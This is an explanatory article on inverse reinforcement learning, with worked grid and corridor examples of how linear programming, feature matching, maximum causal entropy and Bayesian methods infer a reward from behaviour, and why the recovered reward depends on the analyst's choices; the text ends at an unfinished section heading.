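# Inverse reinforcement learning as a description of an agent's goals, and why the recovered reward may not be the true one

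## What is inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a goal that would explain an agent's behaviour. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. The goal is written as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent can do or bring about, and IRL assumes that the agent acts to make the total large. Engineers use IRL to teach robots tasks that people can show more easily than they can define, and scientists have used it to study animals. It also interests anyone who wants to know what a person values or what goal a trained AI system is pursuing, but the reward it finds may fit the behaviour without being the one that produced it.

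### From reward to behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP.

Picture a delivery robot on a grid two squares high and three wide. The robot starts in the bottom-left square. The customer's door is in the bottom-right square, and a flower bed fills the square between them. The squares are the *states*. The *actions* are moves up, down, left and right, wherever the grid allows. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state, and since this robot always ends up where it steers, every one of them is 0 or 1. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.)

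The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each transition from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. Say the robot gets 10 for reaching the door, which ends the run, −4 for rolling into the flower bed, and 0 for anything else. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future; take it to be 0.9. What the agent maximises is the expected value of the discounted sum, called the return:

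$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes the robot's behaviour completely. The *value* of a state is the expected return from there onwards under a given policy. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

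$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right]$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing the agent can do next.

From the start square, moving right gives a reward of −4 immediately and 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9, so its Q-value is 5. Moving up and going round the bed gives the reward of 10 on the fourth move, so its Q-value is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The optimal policy is therefore to go round the bed. Finding the optimal policy from a given reward is called the forward problem.

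### From behaviour to reward

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains an agent's policy or a set of its recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given a Markov decision process with the reward function removed. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the aim as recovering a reward function that, when a reinforcement learner maximises it, should lead the learner to behave much as the demonstrator did.

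Suppose the observer knows that a delivery is worth 10 and wants to find the penalty, c, for crossing the flower bed. Crossing is worth 9 − c and the detour is worth 7.29, so if an optimal robot takes the detour, c is at least 1.71. The observer can't narrow c down any further from this choice, because penalties of 2 and 200 explain the detour equally well. This is a simple example of an ambiguity found throughout inverse reinforcement learning.

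Even this modest conclusion depends on things the observer did not see, such as the discount factor and the dynamics. If the robot's discount factor were 0.7 instead of 0.9, crossing would be worth 7 − c and the detour only 3.43, so the same behaviour would imply a penalty of at least 3.57. If the discount factor were 0.9 but the robot's wheels bogged down in the soil, so that each attempt to leave the bed had a one in four chance of working, crossing would be worth 6.92 with no penalty at all, which is less than the detour is worth. The robot would then go round even if its reward function ignored the flowers, and an observer who didn't know about the mud would wrongly infer a penalty for crossing them.

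In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that the observer generally has to know the states and actions, since a policy maps states to actions, but that versions of the problem differ on whether the dynamics and discount factor are also known. Most methods take the environment as given, and according to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), they get it either explicitly, as a table of transition probabilities, or implicitly, through the trajectories. The states and actions are easy to list for a grid, but not for a person making dinner. *IRL in General Environments* criticises the field for often leaving open how raw observations become a record of human actions, or what other actions the person could have taken.

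### Three models of how reward becomes behaviour

The observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent's policy depends on its reward. According to Skalse and Abate, most current IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

The simplest is **optimality**. The agent takes an action only if no other action in that state has a higher Q-value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

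This model is simple, but a single trip through the flower bed would rule out every penalty above 1.71, even if the robot had gone around it hundreds of times before. The model fits people badly because they make mistakes, get distracted and run out of time to think.

A **Boltzmann-rational** agent makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. Its policy is a softmax of the optimal Q-values, meaning that each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

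$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

The positive number β sets how reliable the agent is. With the penalty back at 4, the two Q-values at the start are 7.29 and 5. A robot with β = 1 sets off on the detour about 91% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 only about 56%. An observer who knows that β is 1 and sees how often the robot sets off on the detour can compute the gap between the two Q-values, 2.29, and from that the penalty itself. The noise is useful to the observer because perfect behaviour gave only a lower bound on the penalty, but the inference depends on having the right value of β.

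A **soft-optimal** agent, which papers usually describe as maximising causal entropy, has a slightly different objective. It collects reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \left( R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \right) \right]$$

H is the entropy of the agent's choice, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely, and α is the weight on it. The best policy for this objective is again a softmax, but of "soft" Q-values, which satisfy their own recursion:

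$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha\right)}$$

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\right) \right]$$

The logarithm in the second formula is a smoothed version of the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that when α = 1, the smoothed version exceeds the true maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

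The two noisy models behave nearly alike on the grid, but they treat the future differently. The Boltzmann-rational robot rates each move as if it would act perfectly from the next step on. The soft-optimal robot's ratings include its own later randomness and the bonus it gets for that randomness. With α = 1, the soft-optimal robot chooses the detour about 93% of the time, compared with 91% for the Boltzmann-rational robot, because the longer route passes through more squares where it can randomise its choice.

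Skalse and Abate illustrate why people might behave this way with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several connections that is slightly faster if nothing goes wrong. An optimal agent might take the connections. Someone who knows they sometimes miss trains will probably go direct, and the entropy term roughly captures that preference for plans that still work after a mistake. Gleave and Toyer give a more practical reason to use the model. It treats poor choices as random errors and gives every action some probability, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under it. None of the three models is a serious theory of the mind, though. Skalse and Abate remark that a full account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

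### Where the problem came from

Control engineers posed a version of the problem in the 1960s. They had good methods for computing the best control law for a system given a performance index, the quantity to minimise, but no similarly good way to choose the index. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, describe designers trying one index after another until the result looked good. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question of which indices make a given control law optimal. To get an answer, he limited himself to linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable and quadratic indices.

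Obermayer and Muckler wanted to put the same question to people. If a human operator at a set of manual controls is performing optimally, by what criterion? Their data were inconclusive. They had already noticed the trouble that would follow the field around, which is that a suitable choice of loss function makes any control system optimal, even an unstable one. (Arora and Doshi describe inverse optimal control as learning a map from states to actions. That doesn't match Kalman's question, which was about the criterion, and other authors simply treat the term as a synonym for IRL.)

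Economists approached the problem differently. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Rust treated the replacements as the solution to a sequential decision problem and estimated the problem's parameters from Zurcher's choices. In such models, behaviour looks noisy because each option's payoff includes a shock that the decision-maker sees but the economist doesn't. IRL researchers usually explain the same noise with the entropy bonus. Kang proves that the same reward gives the same Q-values and policy under both explanations if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale and the entropy weight is 1. So nobody can tell from states and actions alone, however long the record, whether an agent is randomising or responding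 to shocks the observer can't see.

The name "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) and the machine-learning version of the problem date from a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998). By Arora and Doshi's account, Stuart Russell suggested that IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment, for an agent whose behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell wanted to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, as Russell had earlier, and to enable apprenticeship, in which a machine acquires a skill by watching an expert.

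Driving is the usual example of why apprenticeship learning needs inverse reinforcement learning. A good driver trades speed against following distance, lane preference and distance from the curb. Abbeel and Ng (2017) point out in the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who wants to specify the task has to write those trade-offs down explicitly. Engineers often spend much effort adjusting them. The approach became well known through helicopter flight, where researchers recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used reinforcement learning on the recovered reward to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

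### Why not just copy the behaviour?

A machine can learn from an expert without a reward function. In *behavioural cloning*, the learner fits a policy directly to the demonstrations, treating each state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. Its advantages are that it needs no model of the environment's dynamics, no discount factor and no theory of how rational the expert is.

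A clone can fail when its environment changes. Suppose a van parks in the top-middle square of the grid. A clone of the robot that has learned to go up and then right will go up and then steer into the van, over and over. A planner that has the reward function can plan a new route. With the detour closed, crossing the flower bed is worth 5 and never delivering is worth 0, so it crosses. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, give this as a main reason for recovering the reward function, which still applies after a change in the dynamics, while even a slight change can make a learned policy useless.

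The recovered reward carries over to a new environment only if it is right about things the old environment never tested. On the original grid, penalties of 4 and 20 produce the same optimal detour. Behind the van, they lead to different behavior. With a penalty of 20, crossing is worth −11, so the robot does better to stay where it is forever.

### Imitating an agent and learning what it wants

Whether that matters depends on what the reward is for, and Skalse and Abate separate two uses that are easy to run together.

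If the purpose is imitation, any reward that makes the learner perform well will do, even if it isn't the true one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They guarantee that the learner will do nearly as well as the expert, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward, but note that their algorithm may never recover that reward.

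If the purpose is to find out what the agent wants, the reward is itself the result and has to be correct. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a case, a game in which a human's reward function scores both the human and a robot, but the robot does not know that function at the start. The robot is meant to serve the person rather than imitate them. For example, someone who makes coffee every morning at eight would presumably like the robot to make it for them.

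*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that standard IRL assumes people simply act on their preferences, even when that is an inefficient way to convey them. For example, it is much easier to ask a machine for coffee at eight than to make it yourself for several days so that the machine can infer the rule.

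## How do the methods recover a reward from behaviour?

An IRL method has to rule out the rewards that don't fit the behaviour and handle those that remain, of which there are usually infinitely many. How it handles them often determines what the recovered reward looks like.

In a smaller example than the flower bed, a robot lives in a corridor of three squares: left, middle and right. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it pushes against an end wall. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot moves right until it reaches the right-hand square, then keeps pushing against the wall. Most people watching would say that it wants to be in the right-hand square, but the four main IRL methods don't all give that answer.

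### A linear programme

The first method comes from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Its inputs are the agent's complete policy, the dynamics and the discount factor. It assumes that the policy is optimal and that the reward depends only on the state, so the reward to be recovered is a list R with one number per state.

Call the action that the agent takes in each state a₁. Let P_a be the table whose row for state s gives the probability of landing in each state after action a. The value of following the policy is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

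$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

I is the identity matrix, and the inverse always exists when γ is below 1. The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain by choosing a different action once and then going back to the policy. The reward for the present state is the same whatever the agent does, so only the destinations matter, and the test is that P_{a₁}V is at least P_aV in every state. Putting in the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition, which must hold for every other action a:

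$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

The symbol ⪰ means that every entry of the list on the left is at least zero.

In the corridor, write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the rewards of the left, middle and right squares. The robot stays in the right-hand square forever, so that square's value is 10r₃. The middle square is worth r₂ + 9r₃ and the left one r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 8.1r₃. The condition then becomes three inequalities, one for each square in which the robot chose right over left:

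$$-r_1 + 0.1r_2 + 0.9r_3 \ge 0, \qquad -r_1 - 0.9r_2 + 1.9r_3 \ge 0, \qquad r_3 - r_2 \ge 0$$

A reward of 1 for the right-hand square and 0 elsewhere passes, and so does a penalty of 1 for the left-hand square and 0 elsewhere. R = 0 also passes, because multiplying by zero gives zero and the test only requires a result of at least zero. With R = 0 the agent has no preferences, so every policy is optimal. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy.

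To pick one answer, they add two preferences of their own, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes as heuristics for what makes a reward fit the expert's data well. One is a margin: the agent's action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible. The other is a sparsity penalty, which charges λ for every unit of reward, positive or negative, in any state. The method maximises

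$$\sum_s \Big( Q(s,a_1) - \max_{a \ne a_1} Q(s,a) \Big) - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

over the rewards that satisfy the condition and whose size stays under some limit R_max. Without a limit the problem might have no answer, since doubling a reward doubles its margin. A computer can rewrite the whole thing as a linear programme, meaning a linear objective with linear constraints, and standard software solves those quickly.

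For the corridor the total margin comes to 3.42r₃ − 1.62r₂ − 1.8r₁. A square gets a non-zero reward only if each unit adds more to the margin than λ takes away. With R_max = 1, the answers are:

| Sparsity penalty λ | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.62 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.62 to 1.8 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 3.42 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot behaves the same way in every row. A λ of 2 or 3 gives the answer a human observer would give, but the robot's behaviour gives no reason to prefer that range.

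Maximising the margin also biases the method towards rewards that make the agent's choices look clear-cut. On the flower-bed grid, every increase in the penalty for crossing widens the gap between the detour and the crossing, so with a small λ the programme returns the largest penalty that R_max allows. It would return the same penalty for a robot that only just preferred the detour.

In practice nobody has an agent's complete policy, so Ng and Russell wrote a version that needs only recorded trajectories. It describes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as a car's speed. The algorithm starts with a random policy and looks for weights under which the agent does better than the policies generated so far. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. Abbeel and Ng built the next method on the same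 loop.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng's method takes as input a list of k features, the environment without its reward, and recorded trajectories from an expert, who doesn't have to be optimal. It assumes the true reward is w*·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features of state s and w* is an unknown list of weights.

Since the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is too:

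$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = w^* \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\Big]$$

The list μ(π) holds the *feature expectations* of the policy π, the discounted total of each feature the policy collects. An observer can estimate the expert's list, μ_E, by averaging over the recorded trajectories. In the corridor, let each square have a feature that equals 1 when the robot is there and 0 otherwise. Starting from the left, the robot spends one step there, one step (discounted to 0.9) in the middle and all later steps on the right, so μ_E = (1, 0.9, 8.1).

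Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the difference in value between the two policies is

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The bound holds for every list of weights that small, so it holds for the true weights w*, whatever they are. A learner that collects the same features as the expert earns the same reward under any of these weights.

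The algorithm gets there as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, the learner mixes the policies it has collected by picking one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies. Each policy computed in step 4 is optimal for a different set of weights, so the final behaviour may not correspond to a single reward.

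Step 2 does look for a reward, but in the corridor that reward is an unreliable description of the robot, because it changes with the arbitrary starting policy even when the robot stays the same. If the starting policy is to move left in every square, it collects (10, 0, 0), and the weights that best separate the expert from it are (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). The best policy for these weights is to move right everywhere, so the learner matches the expert perfectly and stops. If the starting policy instead shuttles between the left and middle squares, the weights are (−0.43, −0.39, 0.82), and the learner again matches the expert perfectly. The middle square is slightly good under the first set of weights but nearly as bad as the left one under the second.

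This is why Abbeel and Ng promise that the learner will perform well, but not that it will recover the expert's true reward. Their theorems bound the number of rounds and the number of expert trajectories needed. The number of trajectories grows with the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. If the true reward isn't quite linear in the features, the learner's performance falls short in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation.

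"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the method on a simulated motorway with five driving styles, each learned from a two-minute demonstration, and the learned driver reproduced the style every time. The reward weights mostly made sense too. The careful driver's reward penalised collisions, while the reward for a driver trying to hit as many cars as possible gave collisions a weight of +0.23. That reward also gave driving off the left side of the road a weight of −0.11, although the demonstrator's stated aim didn't include staying on the road. The demonstrator may have stayed on the road because the cars were there or because they disliked driving on grass, and the features can't distinguish between these reasons.

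### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies, and mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out this problem and borrows a solution from statistics, which is to choose the most random distribution of behaviour that matches the expert's feature counts. Any other matching distribution would favour some paths over others in ways the feature counts don't justify.

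In a world without chance, the 2008 version makes the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Extending this to a world with chance requires assuming that randomness in the environment has little effect on behaviour, which can lead to badly wrong predictions. Suppose an agent can take a safe route worth 5 or a gamble that pays 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. The lucky path has such a high reward that the 2008 formula predicts the gamble about 60% of the time, as though the agent could choose the lucky outcome. Gleave and Toyer describe the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking.

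The repair is *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, posed the problem this way:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

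(The discounting follows Gleave and Toyer.) No reward appears in this problem. It enters through the standard technique for constrained maximisation, which attaches a price, or Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Call the list of prices θ. The solution is the policy of a soft-optimal agent whose reward is θ·φ and whose entropy weight is 1. With V for the soft value of a state, it is

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big), \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

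The Q-values satisfy the same recursion as before, now with θ·φ as the reward, and together the formulas are called the soft Bellman equations. The Lagrange multipliers θ on the constraints can therefore also serve as reward weights. Under this method's assumptions, the recovered reward is one that would make a soft-optimal agent collect the same features as the expert. On the gamble above, a soft-optimal agent takes the risk less than 1% of the time.

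Ziebart and colleagues proved in the 2010 paper that the most random policy minimises the worst-case error in predicting the agent's actions. They measured error by logarithmic loss and took the worst case over every behaviour with the right feature counts. This is a good reason to prefer that policy if the aim is prediction. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting reward the most non-committal one consistent with the demonstrations. But the proof is about predicting behaviour, and it doesn't show that agents with the most random policies are more common than others or that the reward is more likely to be true.

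The same answer comes from a more familiar procedure, which is to choose the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Score each demonstrated action by the logarithm of its probability, discounting later actions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Each Q contains the discounted V of the next state, and the next term in the sum subtracts it again. (This needs enough data for the recorded transitions to follow the dynamics closely.) After the cancelling, only two things remain, the expert's total reward and the soft value of the starting state:

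$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \theta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_0(s_0)\big]$$

Raising the weight on a feature raises V₀ by the amount of that feature which the model's own policy expects to collect. The slope of the score is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi\Big]$$

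or the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert collects more of a feature than the model does, its weight goes up, and if less, down. At the top of the hill the two sets of counts are equal, which was the original constraint. The whole method fits in a short loop:

```
f_expert = average discounted feature counts in the demonstrations
choose starting weights θ

repeat:
    V[T](s) = 0 for every state s
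    for t = T-1 down to 0:                      # plan backwards
        Q[t](s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ · expected V[t+1](next state)
        V[t](s)   = log of the sum over a of exp(Q[t](s,a))
        π[t](a|s) = exp(Q[t](s,a) - V[t](s))

    f_model = discounted feature counts from running π forwards
    θ = θ + step · (f_expert - f_model)
until f_model is close to f_expert

return θ
```

If the reward is linear in the features, every local maximum of the score is a global maximum, so small enough steps lead to the best weights. When the horizon is infinite, the planner repeats the backward step until the values converge. Kang proves that they always do, and that each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ.

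### One update by hand

In this example, a less reliable robot than the earlier one starts in the left-hand square of the same corridor and makes two moves in each run. In eight runs out of ten, it moves right twice. In the other two, it bumps into the left wall on its first move and moves right on its second, so it ends in the middle.

One feature counts moves that end in the left-hand square and a second counts moves that end in the right-hand square, so a move that ends in the middle earns nothing. The second move of each run counts as 0.9 of a move. The expert's average count is 0.2 for the left-hand square, from the two bumps, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the right-hand square.

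Both weights start at zero. Neither direction then earns more reward, so the soft-optimal robot picks each half the time and the four possible runs are equally likely. Moving left twice gives a left count of 1.9, left then right gives 1, right then left gives 0.9 and right twice gives 0, for an average of 0.95. Only moving right twice reaches the right-hand square, so the average right count is 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225.

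The gradient is the difference:

- left-hand square: 0.2 − 0.95 = −0.75
- right-hand square: 0.72 − 0.225 = 0.495

With a step size of 1, these numbers become the new weights.

We can check whether the update helped by solving the soft Bellman equations again, starting with the last move. That move has no future value to add, so its Q-values are just the weights.

| Robot's position before the last move | Q of right | Q of left | V | Chance of moving right |
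|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.495 | −0.75 | 0.748 | 78% |
| Left | 0 | −0.75 | 0.387 | 68% |

For the first move, going right gives no immediate reward and leads to the middle, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.748 = 0.673. Going left gives a reward of −0.75 and leaves the robot where it was, so its Q-value is −0.75 + 0.9 × 0.387 = −0.402. The model now moves right first in 75% of runs and moves right twice in 58%, up from 25%. Its feature counts are 0.48 and 0.52, so the gaps have shrunk from 0.75 and 0.495 to 0.28 and 0.20.

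If the loop keeps going, the weights settle at about −2.19 for the left-hand square and −0.06 for the right-hand one. The sizeable positive reward that the first update gave the right-hand square has disappeared. The recovered reward describes a robot that avoids the left and very slightly prefers the middle to the right. This solution is correct, since it reproduces both feature counts exactly. In two-move runs the robot never faces a single choice between ending in the middle and ending on the right, so the data contain little information about which of those squares it prefers, and the penalty on the left is enough to explain everything the robot did.

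A third feature for the middle square would have made the problem worse. Every move ends in exactly one square, so adding the same number to all three weights would not change the behaviour, and the recovered weights would depend on the loop's starting weights.

### What the method can do with real data

Ziebart and colleagues developed the 2008 version to model taxi drivers. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and represented the road network as a decision process with more than 300,000 states. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance, on average, with the route the driver actually took, compared with 72.4% when predicting that drivers take the fastest route. So the recovered weights capture something about the drivers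 beyond a wish to save time. But route predictions can't establish whether the drivers care about those 22 features or about other things correlated with them.

The likelihood form also doesn't need a linear reward. An engineer can replace θ·φ with a neural network and follow the gradient in the same way. Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from feature matching and maximum entropy no longer applies in this case, although the method still seems to work well in practice. Later versions, including adversarial IRL, replace exact planning with approximations to handle large environments.

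### Bayesian IRL

The three methods so far each return a single reward or policy. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue that a typical problem contains too little information to justify a single answer. Their method instead assigns a probability to every reward.

Their method takes in the dynamics, the discount factor, a record of states and actions, and a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over rewards that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing any behaviour. The agent in their model is Boltzmann-rational with a known reliability β. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward after seeing the record (the *posterior*) is proportional to the prior times the probability that such an agent would have acted as it did:

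$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here π_R is the Boltzmann-rational policy for the reward R.

In the corridor example with β = 1, we can keep the arithmetic small by considering only three candidates: a reward of 1 for the right-hand square, a penalty of 1 for the left-hand square, and no reward anywhere. Each has a prior probability of one third. The robot then goes from left to middle to right. The probability of those two moves is 59% under the first candidate, 51% under the second and 25% under the third, so the candidates' posterior probabilities are 44%, 38% and 19%. After four more identical trips, the posterior probabilities are 67%, 32% and 1%.

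The zero reward passed Ng and Russell's test, but it becomes improbable here because an agent with no preferences would be unlikely to go right ten times in a row. The other two candidates both remain plausible, as an analyst can see from the posterior. The analyst can also easily use the posterior to work out what to watch next. If the robot stays in the right-hand square on the step after each of its five trips, the odds in favour of the first candidate rise from about 2 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

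Real problems have infinitely many candidate rewards. Ramachandran and Amir handle them with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which takes a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward and checks whether the current best policy is still optimal under the new one. If it isn't, a few steps of planning usually repair it. The walk then moves to the new reward with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, so the constant omitted by the ∝ sign cancels and doesn't have to be computed. In the long run, the walk visits each region of rewards in proportion to its posterior probability.

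This planning takes a lot of computation. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple settings, such as small, discrete problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made each sampling step require much less computation and introduced the first sampling algorithm of this kind for continuous state spaces.

The choice of behavioural model also affects which preferences an analyst infers. In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues compare their own model with the Boltzmann-rational model on a trip with three equally good routes. Their model gives each route a third of the probability. The Boltzmann-rational model splits the probability at every junction, and two of the routes share their first stretch, so it gives those two 25% each and the other route 50%. The split is different on the return trip. If a driver picks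 evenly among the three routes, an analyst using the Boltzmann-rational model would wrongly conclude that the driver has a preference.

How well a posterior represents the ambiguity depends on the prior. On the flower-bed grid with β = 1, any penalty above about 6.3 makes the robot set off on the detour at least 99% of the time. Above that point, the robot's choice hardly distinguishes one penalty from another, so the posterior has nearly the same shape as the prior. If the prior is uniform over penalties from 0 to 20, the average penalty under the posterior is about 11 after the robot sets off on one detour. If the prior runs from 0 to 200, the average is about 101. In both cases, the posterior's wide spread shows how uncertain the penalty remains, while the average mostly reflects the upper limit the analyst chose for the prior.

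People who use these methods usually want a single reward, so they still have to derive one from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir show that the posterior average minimises the expected squared error, and that the best policy for the average reward minimises the expected loss from acting on a wrong guess. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the average can contradict the behaviour it came from. In their example, an agent on a chain of five states always takes an action that tends to move it to the right. Under the posterior average, however, the best action in the leftmost state is to go back to the start, which the agent never did. This happens because the average includes many rewards that fit the behaviour poorly. Choi and Kim recommend the single most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which reproduces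 the behaviour in their example but discards the posterior's information about the alternatives.

### The analyst breaks the tie

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which treats large rewards as unlikely. The programme's sparsity penalty corresponds to this prior. Choi and Kim show that most of the earlier algorithms, including the 2008 maximum entropy method, are likewise equivalent to finding the most probable reward, each for some choice of prior and some measure of how well a reward fits the data.

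A learner's good performance doesn't show that the recovered reward is the true one. Choi and Kim compared several methods on simulated grids where they knew the true reward weights. On a grid with 576 states and 36 features, the maximum entropy method returned weights 6.05 away from the true ones, but its policy was only 0.33 worse than the expert's. A margin-based method returned weights only 0.85 away, but its policy was 10.74 worse. Part of the 6.05 is probably a difference in scale, since a soft-optimal model needs large weights to explain an expert who rarely makes mistakes. Even so, anyone who judged the two rewards by the learner's performance would have picked the one further from the truth.

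The choice of features is the easiest of these to overlook, because the analyst makes it before the method runs. In the two-move corridor, maximum causal entropy IRL attributed the robot's behaviour entirely to the left-hand square. If the analyst removes the feature for that square, keeps only the one for the right-hand square, and repeats the loop on the same ten runs, the weight settles at about 2.62 and the model reaches the right-hand square in 80% of runs, as the robot did. The recovered reward now describes a robot that wants to be on the right, even though the robot's behaviour is the same. The recovered goal therefore depends on what the analyst chose as well as on the runs, whether that choice was the margin, the sparsity penalty, the features or the prior.

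## When is a reward a shorter description than the behaviour itself?

A reward may still be a useful description of behaviour, even though the recovered goal depends so much on the analyst's choices. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, argued that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) rightly list this claim as a presupposition, since it holds for some tasks and fails for others. A short reward that fits an agent's behaviour is some evidence that the agent has a goal, but a long one may be no evidence at all.

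### Counting the bits

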